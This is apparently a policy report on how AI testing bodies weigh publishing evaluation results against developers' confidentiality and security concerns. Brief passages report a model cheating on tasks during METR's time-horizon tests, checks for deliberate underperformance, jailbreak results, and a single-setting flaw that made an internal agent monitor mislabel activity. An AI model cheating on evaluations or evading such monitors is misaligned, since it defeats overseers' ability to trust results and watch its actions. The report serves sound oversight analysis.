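After an institute removes the attack methods, the test questions and the developer's secrets, what remains may give a false impression. A bare count of AISI's successful attacks could mislead readers because, as OpenAI cautioned, the testers had special access. A clean result could also mislead them if the model's safeguards refused every question.

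But if the institute publishes nothing, people will rely on the scores that developers choose to publish about their own products. A partial report from a tester with no commercial interest will usually be better, provided it makes clear what is missing. For example, stating that the testers had access to live classifier scores would largely address OpenAI's concern without revealing how the classifier works.

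Selective publication is harder to correct. If an institute publishes only convenient results, every report may be accurate and the overall picture still wrong. NHTSA reduces this risk by announcing in advance which cars it will test, and it named 37 for the 2025 model year. Its older results tables also had codes for missing data, including one for failed instruments and one for results under review, and noted that being under review did not mean a bad score. The international network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators prepare their experiments and a draft report before they receive the model. An institute may be unable to name an unreleased model in advance, but it could publish its standard list of tests. Once the model is on sale, the institute could show which tests it ran and mark any result it is withholding.

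The institute should not publish a partial report if it is forbidden even to mention a missing fact that would change the conclusion. For example, if a contract forbids it to say that the safeguards were off, it should withhold the number of successful attacks until it can explain how the testers obtained that number. The five items on the Canadian list are a reasonable minimum, and the institute should not publish a report until it can cover each of them at least in general terms. A developer could exploit that rule to block publication by keeping an essential setting secret, so before any testing begins, the agreement should give the institute the right to describe the test conditions.

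## The case for protecting what developers disclose

The test conditions that readers need to interpret a score are sometimes what a developer most wants to hide. A report might explain that a second filter caught most of the dangerous answers the first one missed. That detail helps readers understand the result, but competitors also learn from it that a second filter is worth building.

The developers' case for confidentiality starts from the fact that most testing is voluntary. Companies hold the best evidence of danger, such as the version without safeguards, internal logs, and records of known weaknesses. A developer that expects this material to appear in a public report can hand over less of it, and the report would then be more open but based on less evidence.

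Mistaken disclosures also can't be undone, because competitors read public reports and a published trade secret permanently loses its legal protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing severe risks, lets it withhold information even from reviewers it has chosen if sharing it would endanger the company's legal right to treat the information as confidential. Anthropic expects to do so rarely, and does not accept sensitivity alone as a reason.

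Even honest testers pose a further risk if they work with several developers, because someone who has seen how one company fixed a fault may find it hard to forget the fix when advising the next. CAISI has agreements with at least five developers. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once and having employees watch them work.

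### Four details a competitor would want

Training methods are probably the most valuable. In its October 2024 security plans, Anthropic (2026) listed training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns, among the sensitive assets it would restrict by clearance level. Developers are also secretive about training data. Anthropic describes its own as a "proprietary mix" of sources, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. A test report could reveal a training method if the test involved training. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what an attacker could achieve. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method. OpenAI published that work, but rivals could learn a good deal about how a company trains its products from a similar review of a closed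 model.

A safeguard's design costs more to develop than to copy. A report reveals that design when it explains why an attack failed or worked. But some description is harmless. Anthropic's 2024 plans publicly described four layers of protection: access controls, filters that act during a conversation, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks. A rival could learn the general approach from this, but not the examples Anthropic used to train the filters or the scores at which they block an answer.

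The value of an unreleased capability depends mostly on timing. A rival that reads an unreleased model's coding score can bring forward its own launch or cut its prices. Even the cost of running a test may be informative, because a model that solves a hard task cheaply is probably efficient. Anthropic forbids the outside reviewers of its risk reports from revealing a model's architecture, cost or size.

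A report on safety testing can reveal who a developer's customers are. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from the restrictions its classifiers impose, and a report on those classifiers should mention the exemption. If it gave an example, such as "a vaccine maker in Ohio", a competitor's sales staff might identify the customer, and a thief would know whose account to steal. The report could avoid both problems by leaving out the example.

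### The Frontier Model Forum's conditions for access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, describes its members' practices for outside testing in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), without claiming to set standards. It proposes three protections. Developers provide only the minimum information necessary and protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Assessors follow confidentiality agreements and strict data-handling rules. They must also show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any.

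The requirement to prove security first is the easiest to defend, since a careless tester could expose several companies' secrets at once. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and others, describes one approach in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within its own staff, and classifies its funding and relationships with developers as well as technical material. A small university group might struggle to meet the same standard, so the requirement also favours established testers.

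The minimum a developer must disclose depends on the test. An evaluator using its own methods may need only a representative version of the model and some documentation. An evaluator repeating the developer's test needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that perfect replication may be impossible where it would reveal company secrets. Confidentiality can therefore prevent outside evaluators from catching a developer's mistake by repeating its test.

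Testers also have difficulty judging what they need, because they cannot ask for records they do not know exist. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported that they needed six days over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. The gaps may have been unintentional, but a rule of minimum access still needs a way for testers to ask for more and someone other than the developer to settle disagreements.

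The Forum says much less about publication. It lists sharing findings without exposing proprietary information as one of the problems its members still have to solve.

### What OpenAI requires of outside testers

OpenAI published its terms in November 2025 as "illustrative excerpts". The tester is a "Supplier" in one excerpt and a "Researcher" in another, so the excerpts probably come from more than one contract.

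The contracts' confidentiality clauses can cover the terms of the agreement as well as the evaluator's findings, so an evaluator might need permission to tell readers what its contract prevented it from publishing. Most of the usual exceptions apply, but only one contract excerpt exempts information developed independently by people without access to OpenAI's secrets.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, and some decline it. No payment depends on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to write a favourable report, but an assessor that wants more work still has a reason to please the company.

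**Draft review.** The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI to approve or reject a draft, and do not limit its grounds for refusing.

Evaluators may use their work for non-commercial research and education if OpenAI approves in writing and they reveal no confidential information. The wording allows for contracts in which OpenAI owns the evaluator's work and licenses it back. One contract excerpt exempts published research results from confidentiality if they were obtained with a generally available model, whether or not OpenAI approves. Another requires approval for all publications. An evaluator's freedom to write about a generally available model may therefore depend on which contract it signed.

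OpenAI described a narrower practice to Reuters in October 2026. It said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. This is a clear improvement on the 2025 terms if OpenAI writes it into its contracts, but the statement does not change agreements that evaluators have already signed.

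### What OpenAI recommends in a report

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is a guide to method that asks evaluators to explain what claim they are testing, what tasks they used and which version of the system they tested, including its tools and safeguards. It also asks them to report the time, money and number of attempts they allowed, how they drew out the model's best performance, and how they checked for cheating, refusals and deliberate underperformance.

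The playbook makes these disclosures "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and gives no guidance on what an evaluator should do if this exception covers an important item. It sets no terms for payment, draft review or the right to publish. OpenAI does say it gives evaluators records of a model's reasoning when they need them to detect deception.

An example in the playbook shows how much can depend on a single item. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given reliability. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some tasks, and the estimate fell to about six hours once METR stopped counting those successes. OpenAI could reasonably ask METR to keep the transcripts private, but a report that gave either number without mentioning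 the cheating would give readers a poor understanding of the model.

### How other developers' terms compare

Anthropic has published the most detailed alternative. Its policy lets the company redact its regular risk reports for reasons that include law, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It discloses that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. Outside reviewers see almost the whole text and may publish anything except confidential details, including criticism of the redactions or of Anthropic's conduct. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income. The policy requires a full outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions are significant. Anthropic must also arrange a review, which may be private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the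 company's governance, asks for one. The trust also approves the choice of reviewers.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators with access to its systems. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the other two tiers do not need approval and can publicly challenge the redactions Anthropic requires. METR is in the top tier, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first. Anthropic told Reuters that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work, which is a good reason to let the company comment on their drafts but a weak reason to let it block publication.

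Anthropic used a lighter form of review in a pilot that gave outside researchers data on how people use Claude. Anthropic checked their drafts for accuracy and asked them to correct descriptions of its analysis tool, but left the findings to the researchers.

Google DeepMind and Microsoft have said less about their terms. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others, using encryption to keep the questions from later models. The encryption protects the testers' secrets but does not show who controls the report. A newsletter's analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticised the company's safety rules for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Microsoft promised to "share what we learn" from its agreements with CAISI and AISI, but its announcement gave no terms for confidentiality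 or draft review.

### Secrets and embarrassments

A finding is a competitive secret if a capable rival would build, price or launch something differently after reading it. If only customers, regulators or journalists would act differently, it is merely embarrassing. Publishing an embarrassing finding may still reduce the developer's sales, and Exemption 4 may allow an agency to withhold it. But the argument about lost trade secrets does not apply, because a bad score does not reveal the developer's know-how.

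Consider five sentences in an imaginary report on an unreleased chatbot:

| Sentence in the draft | Use to a rival | Embarrassing? |
|---|---|---|
| "The filter blocks any answer it scores above 0.7, after comparing it with 40,000 examples." | High | No |
| "The filter missed 12 of 100 harmful requests." | Low | Yes |
| "The model completed 60% of the expert programming tasks." | High until release | No |
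| "A named drug company uses the model without the filter." | High | Possibly |
| "The developer supplied the logs two weeks late." | None | Yes |

Under OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, the evaluator would need written approval for each of these five sentences, because they all come from work on an unreleased model. Anthropic's terms for METR come much closer to distinguishing between them. The permitted redactions cover areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The drug company's name would be redacted, and the missed requests and late logs should stay. It is less clear whether the filter's settings count as architecture.

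A model's programming score is useful to a rival only until the model is released, when the rival can run its own tests. OpenAI compared Claude with its own models on programming, writing and safety, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude* (2025). Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access for breaching Anthropic's terms, but continued to allow safety evaluations. Scores also reveal little about how to build a model. The American and British institutes reported in 2024 that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 36% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks and that jailbreaks produced answers it should have refused, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. A competitor could not have copied Claude from either finding. OpenAI's definition of a non-public model sensibly depends on whether the model is public on the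 proposed publication date, but keeping a score secret for two years is much harder to justify.

Developers sometimes withhold information with no obvious competitive value. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's April 2025 safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at first did not mention outside testing, and then referred to "third party external testers" without naming them. The names would not have helped anyone build a better model. The testers may have wanted privacy, but by December Google DeepMind (2025) was naming three of the firms that tested its models.

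Secrecy about training data can also serve more than one purpose. In 2025, a spreadsheet from the contractor Surge AI was found in an open online folder. It listed more than 120 websites that workers could use when helping to train Claude and more than 50 they had to avoid. A rival might have found the list useful, but Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* focused on copyright and legal risk. A developer may be right to call such a list a trade secret, and may also want to keep it from a publisher's lawyers.

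Confidentiality is hardest to judge when the secret information is also the evidence for a finding. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and Anthropic redacted much of the supporting material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the redactions protected commercially sensitive information and avoided giving "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. The commercial argument is convincing here, because rivals would want to copy whatever is speeding up Anthropic's research. But this case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a finding it disliked, since news of faster progress may be welcome to a company preparing to sell shares.

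Safeguards raise a different problem, because a rival that copies a good filter makes its own product safer. The public may gain from the copying even as the inventor loses. That is a reason to encourage developers to license or share their safeguards, but a tester should not make the decision for them by publishing the design. If developers expected testers to publish their designs, they would have less reason to invent safeguards or to show them to testers.

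The commercial case therefore supports protecting a short list of details: training methods, the working details of safeguards, customers' identities and, until release, new capabilities. The parties should write this list into the contract before testing. A developer that wants to remove anything else should have to explain what a competitor could do with it, and potential embarrassment should not be a sufficient reason.

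## The case for withholding results on security grounds

The government may want a developer's secrets withheld even when the developer agrees to publish them. A report on what a model can do in hacking or biology might help an attacker, reveal what the government knows, or help a rival country. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. No official appears to have explained the decision publicly, so the argument for it has to be inferred from how the government and the developers have behaved.

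### What a report can give away

Someone planning an attack has to choose a model, a target and a method, and a test report could save time on all three. If the report shows that one model is much better than the others at finding flaws in the software that runs water plants, a criminal knows which one to use. Even knowing that a method exists can help an attacker, because people will spend months on a problem once they know it has a solution. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in widely used encryption, they withheld both the methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The dates might have helped outsiders work out which models found the weaknesses.

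Reports can also reveal what the government knows. Questions about pathogens show which steps the state's specialists consider hardest. Tests of hacking ability may draw on software flaws that intelligence agencies know about but the software's makers do not. The National Security Agency (NSA), which now has a large role in American testing, has reason to be discreet both because it gathers foreign intelligence and because it protects the government's most sensitive systems.

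A rival state, like a rival company, would be most interested in unreleased models. It would learn from a precise score how far behind it is and which abilities are within reach.

Withholding details of a software flaw for weeks or months may be enough, until users have installed the fix. There is no comparable fix for people's vulnerability to a dangerous pathogen, so an account of how a model helped with one could stay harmful for decades. A security official may therefore want to withhold a result that the developer would be willing to publish on release day.

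### From the May agreements to the November report

When CAISI announced its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, its new director, Chris Fall, described the collaborations as work "in the public interest", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the details from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal was publicly visible, but the claim that White House officials ordered it while they finished an executive order comes from unnamed people quoted by Hindustan Times.

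President Trump signed that order on 2 June, and the White House has published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for testing how well models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but have no duty to tell the public anything. NIST's director has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

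The order also does not forbid CAISI to publish. The classified tests cover only cyber abilities, so the order gives no obvious reason to withhold a report on biology or on a Chinese chatbot's tendency to repeat propaganda.

The halt that Cairncross and other officials requested about a week later was to last while the government put the order into effect, according to the same unnamed people. In the statement the newspaper printed, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied this, but said that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans and that Cairncross was doing "excellent work". Members of Congress from both parties wrote to the administration about the halt, so its existence is well supported, but the motive for it is much less certain.

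CAISI continued to test models privately, according to two sources who spoke to Transformer, but it still released the assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework that Protect Democracy later sued to obtain. The order allowed for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements and barred using the section to create compulsory licensing. By the time the White House finished the framework, every other deadline in the order had also passed. If the halt was meant to last only until agencies carried out the order, August was the natural time to end it.

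The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader, with the head of NIST acting as director (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Two former officials, who asked not to be named, said the administration had recently told the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. According to the story, Congress's questions came in August, though Senator Budd had asked Cairncross in June to allow publication. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

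### Who wanted the halt?

Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to count for more in testing, and the June order was a victory for them. Some officials told Hindustan Times they thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control. These officials resented an order that seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Both accounts may be true, since an official can sincerely believe that a civilian laboratory publishes too much and also want to run the tests.

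OpenAI was CAISI's most visible defender among the developers. In June it published a policy blueprint calling for more money and responsibilities for the center, and Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI could run sophisticated tests. Unnamed people said the company had also lobbied officials to preserve the center's power.

These reported remarks show support for CAISI, but none includes a request that the government publish results on OpenAI's own models. The company had a good commercial reason to prefer CAISI to security officials who might delay a product. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, worried instead that excessive testing would slow releases whoever was in charge. Of the people who took a public position, Budd most clearly opposed the silence itself.

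### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

The public knows much more about a second attempt to control sensitive findings, partly because the companies described it themselves. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve in a reasonable time. A shortcut for solving one of these problems weakens every system that relies on that problem, and replacing those systems takes years. Governments had already begun moving to "post-quantum" methods, which are meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

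Two sets of findings arrived within a week, and people confused them. Anthropic had used unreleased models to study lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new encryption methods. It gave the work to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published four papers on 30 November. The main result was a quantum attack that beats earlier ones only on keys far larger than anyone uses. According to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*, *Nature* had in the meantime asked in a headline whether AI had cracked internet encryption, and speculation had spread to RSA-2048, a common encryption method that the papers did not break.

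*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Elliot Glazer's complaint that two weeks of secrecy had caused "unnecessary panic" over a harmless result. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put*, Knodel (2026) blames the breathless commentary instead and thinks everyone should have waited for the disclosure. Glazer has the better case for this result, since it threatened nobody's current systems. But Anthropic could not be sure of that until it had tested the attack on real keys and other experts had checked the result.

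The other findings are still secret. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not identify the affected methods. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks.

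The *New York Times* reported that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, and the agency did not immediately respond to a question about this, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, to confine such work to small teams that coordinate with the agency. Axios reported that Google also received the request and that nobody outside knew which companies had complied, according to a Turkish summary, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*. The request is therefore known from press reports, while the restrictions on access are on record. The joint statement announced no pause and defended continued testing as a way to give defenders more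 time.

### Goldwasser's distinction

The companies' statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In the first days of December there was a real danger that officials would treat withholding results and slowing research as one policy. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, treats them as separate questions. She argues that researchers should tell those who can repair a system before they tell the world, and allow time for the repair. But she says they should keep looking for weaknesses, because people come to trust a method when it survives attempts to break it. She adds that mathematical discoveries cannot be kept inside one country or a handful of laboratories, so a pause at home would leave foreign attackers free to find the same flaws. Goldwasser co-founded a company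 that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in demand for better cryptography, though her argument does not depend on it.

The case for looking for flaws is persuasive in cryptography, where the weaknesses existed before anyone looked and replacements are already available. An official could still object that a discovery creates something to steal. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that AI companies have themselves proved hackable, so attackers might take a new code-breaking method from the company that found it. Foreign intelligence services are also storing encrypted data that they hope to read later, and changing the encryption now will not protect messages they have already copied. These risks are a good argument for small teams and strong security around the findings, but a poor one for stopping the work, unless American laboratories are so far ahead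 that nobody else would find the flaws before defenders have moved to new systems. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will take longer.

The argument is weaker in biology. Finding a new way to make a pathogen more dangerous does not give defenders a replacement to switch to, and a vaccine may take years, if one is possible. A government could therefore accept Goldwasser's view of cryptography and still restrict some biological experiments and the reports on them.

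### Could officials hide bad news?

An official who can withhold dangerous findings can use the same power to withhold awkward ones, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference. Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that the White House might have CAISI's findings altered or muted to please the technology industry. They have some reason to worry. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job, and some officials connected the removal with the administration's feud with Anthropic, where Burns had worked.

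An earlier NIST report also went unpublished. In October 2024, researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, as well as weaknesses in NIST's own guidance on testing. NIST finished a report near the end of the Biden administration but had not released it by August 2025. MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) reports that it was one of several documents held back because they might conflict with the new administration's policies. MPost is not a strong source for the motive, but if it is right, politics delayed a safety report well before anyone cited the new cyber threat.

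The release of the Kimi K3 assessment during the halt looks suspicious too. Anyone can download that model and remove its safeguards, so a guide to its dangerous abilities would be more useful to a criminal than a guide to a closed American model that the developer can still fix or withdraw. If officials were mainly worried about criminals, they exempted the wrong assessment from the halt. Fear of helping a rival state explains the release better, because China learns little from an American report on a Chinese model, but political convenience explains it equally well.

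Defenders of the new arrangement argue that bringing the center closer to the president could give it more prominence, and perhaps more money. CAISI could use both. In June the Commerce Department briefly cut off access to two Anthropic models, and Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have had little influence on the decision. More access to the president might change that, but it would not show the public whether the evidence supported such an order. Officials could address suspicion about withheld reports more directly by recording why they withheld each one and when they will reconsider it. Having to state that a finding is dangerous, and to whom, would make it harder to withhold one that is merely embarrassing.

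An institute can also work closely with intelligence agencies and still have its findings published. Britain's AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as its interim director. Developers' published accounts of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed vulnerabilities that AISI had found, but none from CAISI.

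### What defenders lose

Hospitals, banks and software makers need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. If CAISI finds that a new model can break into a typical hospital network without help, hospitals would want to know before the model goes on sale. The June order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get better defensive tools.

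The government's best reply is that it can warn people without publishing the finding. It can tell large companies privately, through the clearinghouse that the order created for software flaws, and give everyone else instructions. A hospital, for example, can install an update without understanding the mathematics. The government did roughly this on 2 December, when the NSA advised agencies to upgrade their encryption and to isolate systems they could not fix at once. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others backed the move to new methods.

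A security warning without reasons is hard to act on sensibly. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts had to reassure businesses that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, while still urging them to adopt new algorithms quickly. A small company with one technician has to decide how to rank this work against its other tasks, and hearing of both a "significant threat" and "no immediate threat" is not much help. Eurasia Review proposes that independent reviewers publish short, dated assessments stating what they know, what remains confidential and what readers should do. The advice on what to do matters most to the technician and is usually the safest part to release.

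Private warnings also reach fewer organizations. The government can call ten cloud companies but not every clinic, and companies that don't get a call may feel that their competitors are getting better advice.

### Which parts of a report are safe?

For each part, the institute can ask what an outsider could do with it that they could not do already. Suppose CAISI tests a model's ability to attack the control systems of a water plant, and the developer is about to release it:

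| Part of the report | Possible use to an attacker or rival | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name, the test date and the subjects covered | Very little | On release |
| A broad rating, such as "can attack a small, poorly defended network unaided" | Choosing a model, though a few days of trying it would show the same | On release |
| Exact scores on narrow tasks | Finding the model's greatest strengths | After release, once defenders have had time to prepare |
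| The names of vulnerable products | Attacking them | When users have had time to install a fix |
| Prompts and working attacks | Repeating the attack | Not until a fix makes them useless |
| Test questions and the classified threshold | Learning what the government knows, or training a model to the test | Not while they are in use |
| Advice to operators | Almost none | As soon as it is ready |

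For a biological test, the working method would stay secret indefinitely, and the institute might give only a broad rating even after release. For a model that exists only inside a company, the institute might publish only the advice, because a rival state would learn something from the rating that it could not measure for itself. For models on sale, precedent favours publishing more. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* publicly compared American and Chinese models on cyber tasks, using some private tests.

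Facts that are harmless on their own can reveal a weakness when combined. After the lattice papers appeared, a review group of more than 20 cryptographers urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each, so that engineers could choose a sound replacement. But if a company has tested ten encryption methods and lists the nine that survived, everyone knows which one was broken. To avoid this, the company would have to leave some of the survivors off the list or wait until defenders had replaced the weak method. Repairs can also hint at which method is weak, since outsiders can watch which ones large companies abandon first.

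Withholding a result can itself reveal information. If an institute publishes biology ratings for every model except one, readers will assume that the exception is dangerous, and some may try to get harmful information from it. The institute can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which kinds of detail to withhold and applying the rule to every model, including the harmless ones. This would keep some safe material secret, so the list of exclusions should be short. Halting all assessments also avoids singling out a model, but it withholds the broad ratings and advice as well as the details of attacks.

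## The case for confidential access with independent public findings

Several groups of researchers want AI testing to work like financial auditing, where investors rarely see a company's contracts or bank records but can read the opinion of an auditor who has seen them. Reviewers would see a developer's secrets under strict rules, and the public would get their conclusions, their reasons and a statement of what they held back. Protecting secrets conflicts less with informing the public than it first appears to, because customers and legislators mostly want a judgement they can rely on, rather than the details that competitors and attackers mostly want.

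### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the fullest version of this view. They argue that publication alone cannot create well-founded trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They want outside auditors to check developers' safety and security claims against internal evidence. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, evaluates AI systems, so it has a stake in the demand for audits.

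An audit can be right about a product and still mislead readers about the company. The developer may be using a riskier model internally, or may loosen a filter a week after the test. A review of OpenAI's public products, for example, would not have covered the internal prototype involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The paper therefore grades audits by how much of the company the auditor examined and how much the auditor took on trust:

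| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an external connection, and a few internal documents | "In three weeks we found no sign that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks." | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and anything the developer hides |
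| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, incident records and staff interviews | "We repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules." | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed models and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | "The company has no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size." | Tampered monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties |
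| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat." | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The level shows how much the conclusion depends on trusting what the company says. A clean report at level 1 is decent evidence against obvious carelessness in one product, but very weak evidence against deceit. The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, it described only level 1 as immediately achievable and said level 4 might be possible by late 2027 with enough investment.

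The cost estimates are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, CAISI's whole annual budget would pay for only about ten reviews at level 2, so private auditors would probably have to do much of the work.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do, when a company denies access without an adequate reason. This is a useful check on the industry's principle of minimum access, because companies could no longer safely avoid a bad finding by withholding a document.

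### Working inside the developer's offices

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) takes deep access further by proposing that evaluators work in the developer's offices, with about the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. In some ways this threatens secrets more than remote testing does, since visitors overhear conversations. But remote testers often need login credentials and sensitive data sent over the internet, while a visitor can use a company laptop in a supervised room. Patent litigation offers a precedent. One side's experts can read the other side's source code on its secured computers, without taking copies, and the owner logs every inspection.

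A pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 showed that evaluators without internal access may miss serious flaws. One evaluator from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the software mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitor was much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

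The paper recommends that the parties settle four kinds of terms before the work begins. The first kind covers access, and under it evaluators should have the right to see what comparable employees can see and a procedure for requesting more. The developer should grant relevant requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it must explain that reason to the evaluator. Such a term would have helped METR and Redwood Research in their investigation at OpenAI.

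Terms on information handling protect the developer. The developer can require company devices, log what evaluators open, restrict the copies they take away, and set rules for storing, reviewing and deleting their notes. Charnock and colleagues warn, however, that excessive control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine the review's independence, or at least its credibility.

A developer's control over an evaluator's notes is especially dangerous because the developer can use it before there is a report to dispute. Suppose an evaluator records that a monitor failed in 12 of 40 trials, and the developer's lawyers delete the figure before the notes leave the building. A contract that forbids the developer to redact unfavourable findings would not help, because the finding might never reach the draft. The paper mentions one alternative, escrow, in which a neutral party holds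 the notes. This seems much better than review by the developer's lawyers, because it keeps the notes secure without letting the developer edit them.

To protect independence, evaluators would disclose financial and personal ties and wait before taking a job with a developer they had assessed or one of its competitors. The waiting period also protects trade secrets. But few people have the necessary skills, so a strict rule could leave too few evaluators. The paper therefore emphasizes disclosing and managing conflicts.

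Legal protection would include a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue evaluators over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. The agreement would preserve whistleblower rights and require evaluators, where the law allows, to warn the developer if someone demands their records in court. This warning matters because private reviewers cannot promise absolute secrecy either. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

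Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and to keep editorial control. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, so the public would learn only the review's purpose and dates. Such a clause might attract nervous developers, but it would also let them limit publication to the reviews they liked. The paper's final recommendations rightly leave it out.

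### Different versions for different readers

The Canadian institute's list of items for public reports sets a minimum for openness, and the institute distinguishes three audiences for the rest. According to ISED, the public should get enough information to understand a result without getting help to misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to make repairs.

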